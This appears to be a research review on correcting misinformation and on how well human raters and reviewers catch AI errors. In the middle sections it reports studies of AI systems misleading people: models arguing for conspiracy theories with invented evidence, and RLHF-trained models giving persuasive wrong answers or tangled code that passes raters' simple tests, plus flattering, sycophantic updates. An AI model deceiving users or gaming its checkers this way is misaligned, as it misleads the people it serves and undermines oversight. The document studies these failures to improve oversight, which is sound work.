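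The two sides disagree more about how to describe the results than about how corrections affect people. Both accept that corrections on scientific subjects reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reaches the same conclusion about corrections generally and adds that they work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. A detailed explanation takes longer to write than a label that says "false", so some of the refutation effort described in the previous section goes toward making the correction work.

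### Belief regression

Most experiments measure belief within minutes of the correction. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two panel experiments, with a total of 6,983 participants, that surveyed people again later. Fact-checks changed their beliefs immediately, but the effect largely faded within two weeks. Simple reminders of the correction made the effect last significantly longer.

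Belief regression is the drift of a corrected belief back towards its earlier level. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues tracked it over a month. Their 612 participants rated 16 myths and 16 facts from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). About two-thirds then read a short verdict on each statement, with an explanation and a reputable source, while the rest were a control group. Everyone rated the statements again straight away and a month later. Those who had read the corrections also said whether they remembered the researchers calling each statement true or false.

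The researchers measured regression by the share of the initial change that people lost again:

regression = (belief after a month − belief right after the correction) / (belief before the correction − belief right after it)

Someone who goes from 6 to 2 after the correction and rises to 4 a month later has lost half of the change and scores (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the person is back where they started. About 78% of participants scored between 0 and 1. For eight of the myths, which the researchers had selected for a fair comparison with the facts, the average score was 0.49.

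Participants believed the myths in 12% of cases right after the corrections and in 27% a month later. They may have forgotten the corrections or stopped finding them convincing, and the memory question helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Share of all ratings of corrected myths | Right after the correction | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the myth | 11.7% | 27.4% |
| Believed it, while remembering that the researchers had called it false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
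| Believed it, and thought the researchers had called it true | 4.1% | 15.6% |

Outright disagreement with the corrections hardly changed, but cases of people remembering the opposite of what a correction said nearly quadrupled. After adjusting for imprecise measurement, Swire-Thompson and colleagues estimated that memory accounts for 66% of the variation between people in how far their beliefs regressed. The unadjusted correlation of 0.58 corresponds to about 34%.

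Part of the link may also come from belief affecting the memory ratings. Someone who has forgotten the correction and now finds the myth plausible might well guess that the researchers had called it true. The panel experiments are stronger evidence that forgetting causes at least some of the regression, because the researchers intervened by giving people reminders, and the corrections lasted longer.

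It also means that the work of refuting a claim may continue after the refutation is published. Someone who needs a correction's effect to last a year may have to repeat the correction several times, while the person who made the false claim need do nothing more.

### Do corrections backfire?

The common worry that correcting a myth can make people believe it more comes partly from a study by Skurnik and colleagues, in which people read vaccine information set out as "myths and facts". Half an hour later, their attitudes to vaccination were less favourable than those of people who had not read it. The proposed explanation was that repeating a myth to deny it makes it sound more familiar, and people soon forget the denial. Many researchers have cited the study, but *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) points out that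 the study is hard to evaluate because it remains unpublished.

Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the effect. Wahlheim and colleagues list several rigorous studies that looked for it under suitable conditions and didn't find it. In *Debriefing works*, people who had read invented news stories in an earlier experiment and then learned that the stories were false later rated them slightly less truthful than invented stories they had never seen. If familiarity were stronger than the correction, they should have rated the stories they had read as more truthful.

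In the month-long study, about 10% of participants believed the myths more at the end than at the start. That figure alone is weak evidence of backfire, because people's ratings of the same statement vary from month to month even if nobody corrects them. If someone's belief had barely changed after the corrections, a very small shift could put it above its starting point. On average, participants still believed the myths less than they had at the start.

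Another version of the worry is that people defend a claim more strongly when a correction threatens their political side. Corrections that conflict with people's worldview do work less well, but they usually still reduce belief in the claim. Backfire may occur with particular people or messages, but it has little support as a general reason not to correct errors.

Fact-checkers can repeat the claim they are refuting. Four experiments in a 2021 study compared corrections that began with the myth with corrections that began with the fact, and three of them also tested corrections that gave only the fact. The order made little consistent difference. The researchers concluded that getting corrections to the people who hold the false belief matters more than perfecting the wording.

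### AI as a corrector

A published fact-check gives every reader the same explanation, but people believe the same claim for different reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer each believer individually. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing, and the model argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

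The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, so a person who started at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64. Belief also fell among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the conversations reduced belief in other conspiracy theories too. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the analysis, which now covers 2,044 believers, and the main result stayed the same. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

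The reduction was still there two months later, much longer than the two weeks in the panel experiments, although the follow-up covered only the first of the two studies. This may be because people remember a correction better when they write down their reasons and read answers to them than when they read a short fact-check. This is a guess, because the experiments being compared had different participants and claims.

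Costello, Pennycook and Rand then tried to find out which part of the conversation changes people's beliefs. In *Just the facts* (2025), they assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked them to debate the AI, and when the AI kept its answers short or gave information without trying to persuade. It disappeared only when they told the AI to persuade people without using counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. The evidence therefore seems to matter more than any special trust in machines.

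Evidence may still need to be tailored to the person. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested AI conversations about conspiracy theories that were just forming in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some of the 789 participants discussed their theory with the AI, while others read a fixed fact sheet or chatted with the AI about something else. Those who discussed their theory ended up believing it less than the comparison groups did (d = 0.38).

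Full Fact's writers spend hours producing one article for everybody, whereas a language model can write a separate answer for each reader in seconds. The last part of refutation therefore takes much less work, provided that the model is right and that somebody can tell when it isn't.

### When the AI argues for the false side

A model that can talk people out of a false belief might be equally good at talking them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory. Since 91% of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check, arguing in favour nearly always meant misleading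 the participant.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants. The researchers removed almost all the safeguards from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and allowed it to invent evidence. When it argued for a theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1 points. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment showed no average advantage for the truth. That result is relevant to debate between AI systems, which relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

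The model moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one, a difference that the averages don't show. It seems that arguing for a theory led many people to think it might have some truth to it, while arguing against one led a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

Participants could have checked little of what they were reading. A typical conversation took about five minutes and contained around 13 specific, verifiable claims. Experts in the study by Huang and colleagues needed 25 minutes per claim to check technical reports, and at that rate checking all the claims in a conversation would take more than five hours. Claims about famous conspiracies are probably quicker to look up, but nobody could check them all during the conversation.

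The participants also did not seem to notice that something was wrong. About a quarter of the model's claims in favour of a conspiracy theory were false, compared with 12% of its claims against one. Yet people rated its arguments for conspiracies as stronger, more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after those arguments than after the arguments against. A later section considers whether people who rate AI outputs for training make similar mistakes.

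### Undoing the damage, or preventing it

Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy read a notice saying that the AI had probably given them false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. Belief also ended below its starting level when the researchers repeated the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, which had promoted conspiracies just as readily despite its safeguards.

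Unlike most corrections, this one came within minutes, addressed exactly what each person had read, and included an admission from the people responsible that they had set out to deceive. In Walter and Tukachinsky's analysis, corrections are more effective when they are prompt and when they come from the original source. A fact-check published four days later by an organisation the reader has never heard of is unlikely to work as well.

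In the third experiment the researchers tried prevention. They told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took.

| Standard GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against it | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed to invent evidence | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
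| Told to use only truthful arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the model's power to mislead by more than half but had little effect on its power to correct. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, the model didn't really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before. The two rows come from separately recruited groups, and the people in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers also call all the results of this experiment exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

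Belief still rose by 4.6 points, mostly because of true statements. A model can mislead by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing two true claims side by side so that they imply a false one. A reviewer who checks each claim separately, as many automatic fact-checkers do, would pass nearly everything in such a text and miss its false conclusion.

Some developers' training has a similar effect to the instruction. In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models. They kept each model's normal safeguards but told it that it could invent evidence.

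| Model told to argue for the conspiracy | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 reduced belief in the conspiracy because it argued against it in most cases, contrary to its instructions. The other three models increased belief substantially. Of those three, Gemini made the most false claims and had the smallest effect, so inventing more evidence does not necessarily make a model more convincing. All four models now have successors, so the results are better evidence of what safeguards can achieve than of how any current model behaves.

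The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Here the truth did have an advantage. Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Conversations in favour of a theory had much less effect on what people would post, even with models that greatly raised belief. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Nobody published anything, so these are only stated intentions.

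In all four experiments, participants rated their belief only before the conversation, immediately after it and, where they had a debriefing, immediately after that. The researchers could hardly have left people deceived for two months to see whether the false belief lasted, but they could have contacted debriefed participants weeks later to see whether the corrections did. In the month-long study of myths, the share of corrected claims that people believed rose more than twofold, so some of the beliefs that the debriefing removed may have returned.

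## How raters come to approve wrong answers

When a paid rater approves a wrong answer from an AI model, the approval may become training data for the model's next version. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A rater had three minutes to consult a long passage and decide which of two statements about open-access journals was right. A language model had wrongly chosen the statement that redirecting funds would bring publishers more money, and had backed it with quotations and figures that the researchers classed as fabricated. The rater agreed with the model and gave the statistics as a reason.

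That verdict was only a measurement, but in ordinary training it would be one of thousands that a reward model learns to predict. Suppose raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, and 40% of them prefer the wrong one. By the formula given earlier, the reward model then scores the right answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. The mistakes weaken the signal, but training still pushes the language model towards right answers. If 65% prefer the wrong answer, the reward model scores that answer about 0.6 points higher, and training pushes the language model towards wrong answers. Hiring more raters averages out careless slips but doesn't help with a mistake that most of them make.

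Developers can also repeat the cycle by having people rate the updated model's answers and using those ratings to refine the reward model (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Raters in the second round then judge answers from a model that training has already adapted to the first-round raters' preferences.

### Three minutes to read, ten to test a program

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In the reading task, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

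The researchers trained the reading model twice, using a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters instead. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This measure correlated with the raters' judgments almost as closely as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63).

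To measure the effect on people, the researchers hired 35 freelancers to judge reading answers and ten students with Python experience to judge programs. Each group judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. A correct verdict on a reading answer paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. Students earned between $1 and $9 per verdict on a program, depending on whether the verdict was correct and how confident they were.

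| Task and reward | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after training | Raters' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setup and 18.3 points in programming. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved. The false-approval figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increases don't reflect a change in which questions the model failed. In the first row, raters choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

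The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and the freelancers used their full three minutes either way. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the freelancers and 90% of the students, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

The students' stated confidence is less informative, because the payments discouraged them from admitting doubt. A student who thought a verdict had an even chance of being right could expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence ratings as probabilities.

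Models trained directly on correctness became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the effect.

### How the trained models persuaded

Before training, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. It might defend one option at first and the other by the end, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were consistent, its invented evidence was plausible, and its reasoning errors were subtler. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a rater who looked up a quotation would find it there.

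The trained programming model used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Student raters who couldn't follow a program had to test it instead, and the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests they wrote. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. The trained model also made fewer of the errors people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

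Nobody had asked for programs like these, but the reward for passing two simple tests favoured programs that pass simple tests, and raters relied on simple tests too. Training made the errors harder to find, while the time limit stayed the same.

### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the original code, they got a similar result, in which the reward rose but accuracy did not. But the trained models picked the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so the researchers became suspicious and went through the code.

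They found that it cut every passage down to a small opening portion before the language model read it. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model never received the passage. Since the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the language model could increase its reward almost only by arguing more persuasively.

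Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer language model but again gave it shortened passages and gave the reward model none, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and had limited programs to 384 tokens, which could by itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

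The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that cutting long texts is common in training software and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

The second point has some merit, since a refutation that takes more time than the rater has might as well be impossible. But this reward model could check nothing, unlike a rater who has the passage and three minutes. The reply also doesn't justify training a model on questions it cannot answer. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, though they do show that persuasion learned from a judge without the passage can also work on people who have the passage but little time. The programming results have held up better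 because the reward came from running the program, but nobody has repeated the programming experiment with the cuts repaired.

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and they say this has already happened in products whose developers trained on user feedback.

### What false approvals do in other training runs

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The paper also cites an analysis of Anthropic's training data in which raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs.

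*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language before and after training on feedback. After training, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common. A rater could look up an unverified claim, but the other three often contain no false statement to catch.

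*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found much less damage from false approvals. Zhang trained small language models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding some for passing about three tests per task and others for passing about a hundred different ones. Many faulty programs passed the short set. Zhang examined all 2,821 of the main model's programs that were rewarded under the short set but failed the long one, and found real bugs in about 48%.

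After 400 training steps, however, the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks. False approvals were no more frequent than at the start, even in a run twice as long. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the weak tests rewarded existing errors without making them more common.

Zhang's result conflicts less with Wen and colleagues' programming result than it first seems to. Correctness hardly changed in their experiment either, and the main change was in how often people noticed the errors. Zhang didn't ask anyone to read the programs, so the study couldn't measure that. Zhang's models were also very small, and larger ones might learn to exploit weak tests.

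Such errors do more harm on difficult tasks, even if the checker stays exactly as good. Let *a* be the chance that the model's answer is right and *e* the share of wrong answers that the checker approves, and suppose it approves every right answer. *Mining or Synthesis?*, a 2026 paper on training models in mathematics, gives the share of approvals that are false as

(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

If raters approve every right answer and 10% of wrong ones (e = 10%), 9% of approved answers are wrong when the model is right half the time, and 66% are wrong when it is right only 5% of the time. When experts rechecked approved answers for the paper, they found more false approvals on problems that had taken the model more attempts.

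### Would raters notice their own mistakes?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then explain each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Some defended the rejected answer with reasons drawn entirely from its text, including one who called an answer "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

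The result suggests that asking raters to justify their choices is a weak safeguard against mistakes. The 91% figure is not an error rate for training data, because ordinary rating software doesn't swap answers.

Wu also reversed some of the labels in a real set of human preferences and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers worked no better than picking at random. The reward model's score for the chosen answer still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

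### Planted errors in an AI judge's scores

Researchers can measure how well people check an AI by planting errors in its output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. In a second round, these raters saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had replaced 34 of the AI's 120 scores with ones at least two points away, but later excluded eight of these as invalid, leaving 26 planted errors. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

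The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They were somewhat better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors, so most objections were justified. If only 5% of the scores had been wrong, and the experts' catch rate and false alarm rate had stayed the same, they would have raised about four false alarms for every error they caught.

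In Dong and colleagues' study, experts rating teaching videos changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without acting on it. But an expert who has already rated a video and then spots a bad AI score has good reason to keep the original rating. The 17% figure may be more concerning if the experts were ignoring good advice. The PhD students in Huang and colleagues' study, by contrast, accepted four out of five justified corrections. They were judging factual claims with evidence attached, whereas the quality of a teaching video is partly a matter of opinion.

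The AI also caught errors that the experts missed. One biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

The study has several limits. A single researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, and no control group rated the videos twice without the AI. The researchers also kept only the planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video. Experts might catch fewer of the errors an AI makes on its own, since recognizing some of those requires outside knowledge.

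### Do corrections work on raters?

A rater who has been warned that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know where they are. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of these, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study were shown a similar warning and still let more than half of the planted errors pass.

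Specific corrections can do better, as the debriefings did in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments. But those participants were judging their own beliefs rather than an AI's answers.

The claim that the continued influence effect carries over to paid raters is an inference. To test it directly, researchers could tell raters that an answer they had approved was wrong, then have them judge new answers that depend on the same false claim, immediately and again some weeks later. Wen and colleagues could not have detected such an effect in their experiment, because they did not tell raters about mistakes and showed no rater the same question twice.

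A rater who has accepted an invented statistic may use it to judge the next answer on the same subject, and a later retraction may not undo that judgement. Wu cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices between photographs of faces, and the swaps affected which faces those people chose later. The effect may be weaker in raters, who have little personal stake in the claims they judge, may earn more for being right, and often move on to an unrelated subject. It is probably stronger in someone who reviews the same system's work for months and builds up a picture of the subject partly from its earlier answers.

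Bad labels are easier to remove than false beliefs because a developer can delete them and retrain the reward model, but someone has to find them first. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings, had a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months until people inspected the data by hand. According to Wu, the corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of the examples. Any model trained on the old ratings would still reflect them until its developer retrained it.

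### When the answer key is wrong

Checkers also reject right answers, sometimes because the reference solution is itself wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with an expert's solution. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3, but the first round of marking had given it a lower score. The researchers asked the experts to recheck several supposed mistakes and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

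*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists audited all 250 questions in four physics collections on which GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on every attempt. The model was at fault in 12, the question or its reference solution was defective in 143, and the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in 95. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution was written as √6P/18, which is equal.

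These proportions don't apply to physics questions in general, because a strong model's repeated failure on a question is a sign that the question may be defective. Even so, 86 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert questions, turned out to be defective.

As models improve, disagreement with the answer key becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and the model never makes the same mistake as the key. If the model gets half of the problems wrong, the key is wrong in about one disagreement in ten. If the model gets only 2% wrong, the key is wrong in nearly three out of four. A reviewer who sides with the key by default will then usually be mistaken, and finding out which is right may take as long as solving the problem again.

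*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) argues that false approvals do more harm in training than false rejections, because they reinforce bad behaviour, while false rejections mainly slow learning. A grader using a wrong answer key makes both errors every time the problem comes up, rejecting the right answer and approving one particular wrong answer. Ansari and colleagues advise developers to expect some errors of this kind and to choose training methods that can tolerate them.

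Rechecking only the answers where the model and the key disagree also misses any mistake they share, because the answer passes and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

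## How much checking is worth doing as output grows

The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment would presumably have caught more errors with more time, but a reviewer with other work waiting has to stop at some point. When to stop depends on how often the outputs are wrong, how quickly a reviewer can find an error, and how much damage a missed error does. A short piece of mathematics from naval search theory combines these factors.

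### When to stop looking

In 1946 the mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote a report for the US Navy on how the chance of finding something grows with the time spent looking. If a searcher looks steadily and never gets a better idea of where the target is, the chance of having missed it so far shrinks by the same proportion every minute. In 1957 he worked out how to divide a limited amount of searching among several places. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies these results to a person checking a draft written by an AI model. The paper is a preprint that a single independent researcher prepared with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, but readers can check its main formulas by hand with a few lines of calculus.

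Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, and k the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/k)

If k is 5, a checker finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. A found error costs R minutes to repair. An escaped one costs c minutes, which somebody has to spend later on dealing with the consequences. The expected cost of a draft, once it exists, is therefore

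V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The chance that the next minute turns up an error is about (q/k) × e^(−V/k), and each error found saves c − R minutes, so the checker should stop when

(q/k) × e^(−V/k) × (c − R) = 1

At the very start V is zero, and the first minute pays for itself only if q is greater than k/(c − R). This is the break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than it saves. Above it, solving the equation for V gives the best checking time:

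best V = k × ln(q / break-even rate)

Suppose errors take 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and each missed error leads to a loss of 600 minutes. The break-even error rate is 5/590, about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes. The average total time per draft, including time lost to missed errors, is then 18 minutes, compared with 60 minutes if nobody checks. These figures, and the later ones based on the same times, are calculated from the model rather than measured.

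About 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. This equals the break-even rate because the checker stops when the remaining chance of an undetected error is too small to justify another minute, and that point depends only on k, R and c. If 30% of drafts were wrong, the checker would spend 18 minutes on each, and the same 0.85% would go out with an error. A better AI model therefore makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until the model's error rate drops below 0.85%. At that point checking stops, and further improvements do reduce the errors that get through.

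### Errors that are harder to find

As errors become harder to find, the amount of checking worth doing first rises and then falls. In the table, the error rate stays at 10% and the other costs are unchanged.

| Average time to find an error (k) | Break-even error rate | Best checking time | Drafts that escape with an error | Average cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 18 minutes |
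| 20 minutes | 3.4% | 22 minutes | 3.4% | 43 minutes |
| 50 minutes | 8.5% | 8 minutes | 8.5% | 59 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 10.2% | None | 10% | 60 minutes |

As k rises, the checker needs longer to reach any given chance of finding an error, but each minute of checking also saves less time on average. With k at 50, the first minute has a 0.2% chance of finding an error. Finding one saves 590 minutes, so that first minute saves 1.18 minutes on average, only slightly more than it takes. After eight minutes, further checking takes more time than it saves. Checking for the full eight minutes lowers the average time lost per draft from 60 minutes to about 59, so a busy reviewer would lose very little by skipping it.

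Hard-to-find errors therefore weaken oversight in two ways. A reviewer catches fewer of them per minute and, past a certain point, also has good reason to spend less time looking. An overseer who was free to decide how long to spend on programs like those written by Wen and colleagues' trained model could sensibly have chosen to check less.

### What changes if the assumptions fail

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, though some matter little. It assumes that the checker commits to the full checking time in advance. If checkers instead stop at the first error they find, Lijo calculates that escapes are no longer constant but fall from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong to 0.77% when 10% are and 0.60% when 30% are. This means slightly more errors get through when the AI model is better. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would use up time without changing how many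 real errors escape.

The shape of the detection curve matters more. In some work, a checker finds the obvious errors quickly and the rest much more slowly. In other work, a checker finds very little until they begin to understand the material. When Lijo tried a curve of each type, the formula for the best checking time no longer worked, and the share of errors that escaped changed with the error rate. The model also allows only one important error per draft, whereas the deep research reports that Huang and colleagues studied can contain hundreds of claims.

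Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a checker who keeps looking will eventually find any error. More time might not have helped the experts in Dong and colleagues' study who all missed the mistake in the biology video. Suppose the checker can't find a fifth of errors, however long they look. If 10% of drafts are wrong, 2% of all drafts will get through with errors for this reason, and another 0.85% because further checking isn't worthwhile. A better AI model would then reduce the errors in the finished work after all, since fewer drafts would contain errors the checker can't find.

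### The same hours, ten times the output

So far, the checker could give every draft the best checking time, but a fixed team cannot do this once there are too many drafts. In the first example, where k is 5 and 10% of drafts are wrong, reviewers need about 205 hours to give 1,000 drafts the best checking time. If the AI system produces 10,000 drafts and the reviewers still have 205 hours, each draft gets a tenth of the best checking time.

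| With 205 hours of checking | 1,000 drafts | 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per draft | 12.3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Errors in the drafts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | About 91 | About 220 |
| Errors escaped | About 9 | About 780 |

Output grows tenfold, and escaped errors grow about ninetyfold. The reviewers also catch more than twice as many errors as before, so a manager who counts only caught errors might conclude that oversight has improved.

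An extra hour of checking at this point would save about nine hours of later trouble, so an organisation that could hire more reviewers would do so until it had about 2,050 hours of checking. If it can't, it needs drafts with far fewer errors or errors that are far easier to find. Making errors ten times quicker to find would bring the share of bad drafts back to 0.85%, but would still leave about 85 errors. The AI's error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1% to leave only nine errors at the original checking speed.

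Spreading the hours evenly is the best plan only if reviewers can start finding errors immediately. In that case, it would let about 780 errors through, compared with about 909 if reviewers checked 1,000 of the drafts properly and ignored the rest. But if it takes a minute to understand each draft, the even spread leaves only 14 seconds per draft to look for errors, and about 955 would get through. Reviewers would then do better to concentrate on fewer drafts.

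In a short opinion piece, Monperrus draws a stronger conclusion from the same mismatch: "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." He argues that overloaded reviewers burn out, cut corners and end up approving everything, so AI systems should review as well as write. The calculation supports only part of this, because reviewers with 1.2 minutes per draft still catch more than a fifth of the errors if they keep trying. Monperrus predicts that they will stop trying, but he offers no measurements of this behaviour.

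### Trusting the drafts too much

A checker has to guess how often the drafts are wrong, and the guess determines how long checking seems worthwhile. Suppose the true rate is still 10% but the checker believes it is 1%. The best checking time then appears to be 50 seconds rather than 12 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts pass with an error instead of 0.85%.

This checker spends about 12 fewer minutes per draft than one with the right belief, but once the consequences of the extra errors are included, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. Lijo gives the loss from underestimating the error rate by a factor of m as k × (m − 1 − ln m), provided the checker still does some checking. Overestimating the rate by the same factor causes a smaller loss. A checker who overestimated it tenfold, and so believed that every draft was wrong, would waste only seven minutes per draft.

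The sizes of these effects depend on the exponential detection curve, but under any detection curve, a checker who believes errors are rarer has no reason to look for longer.

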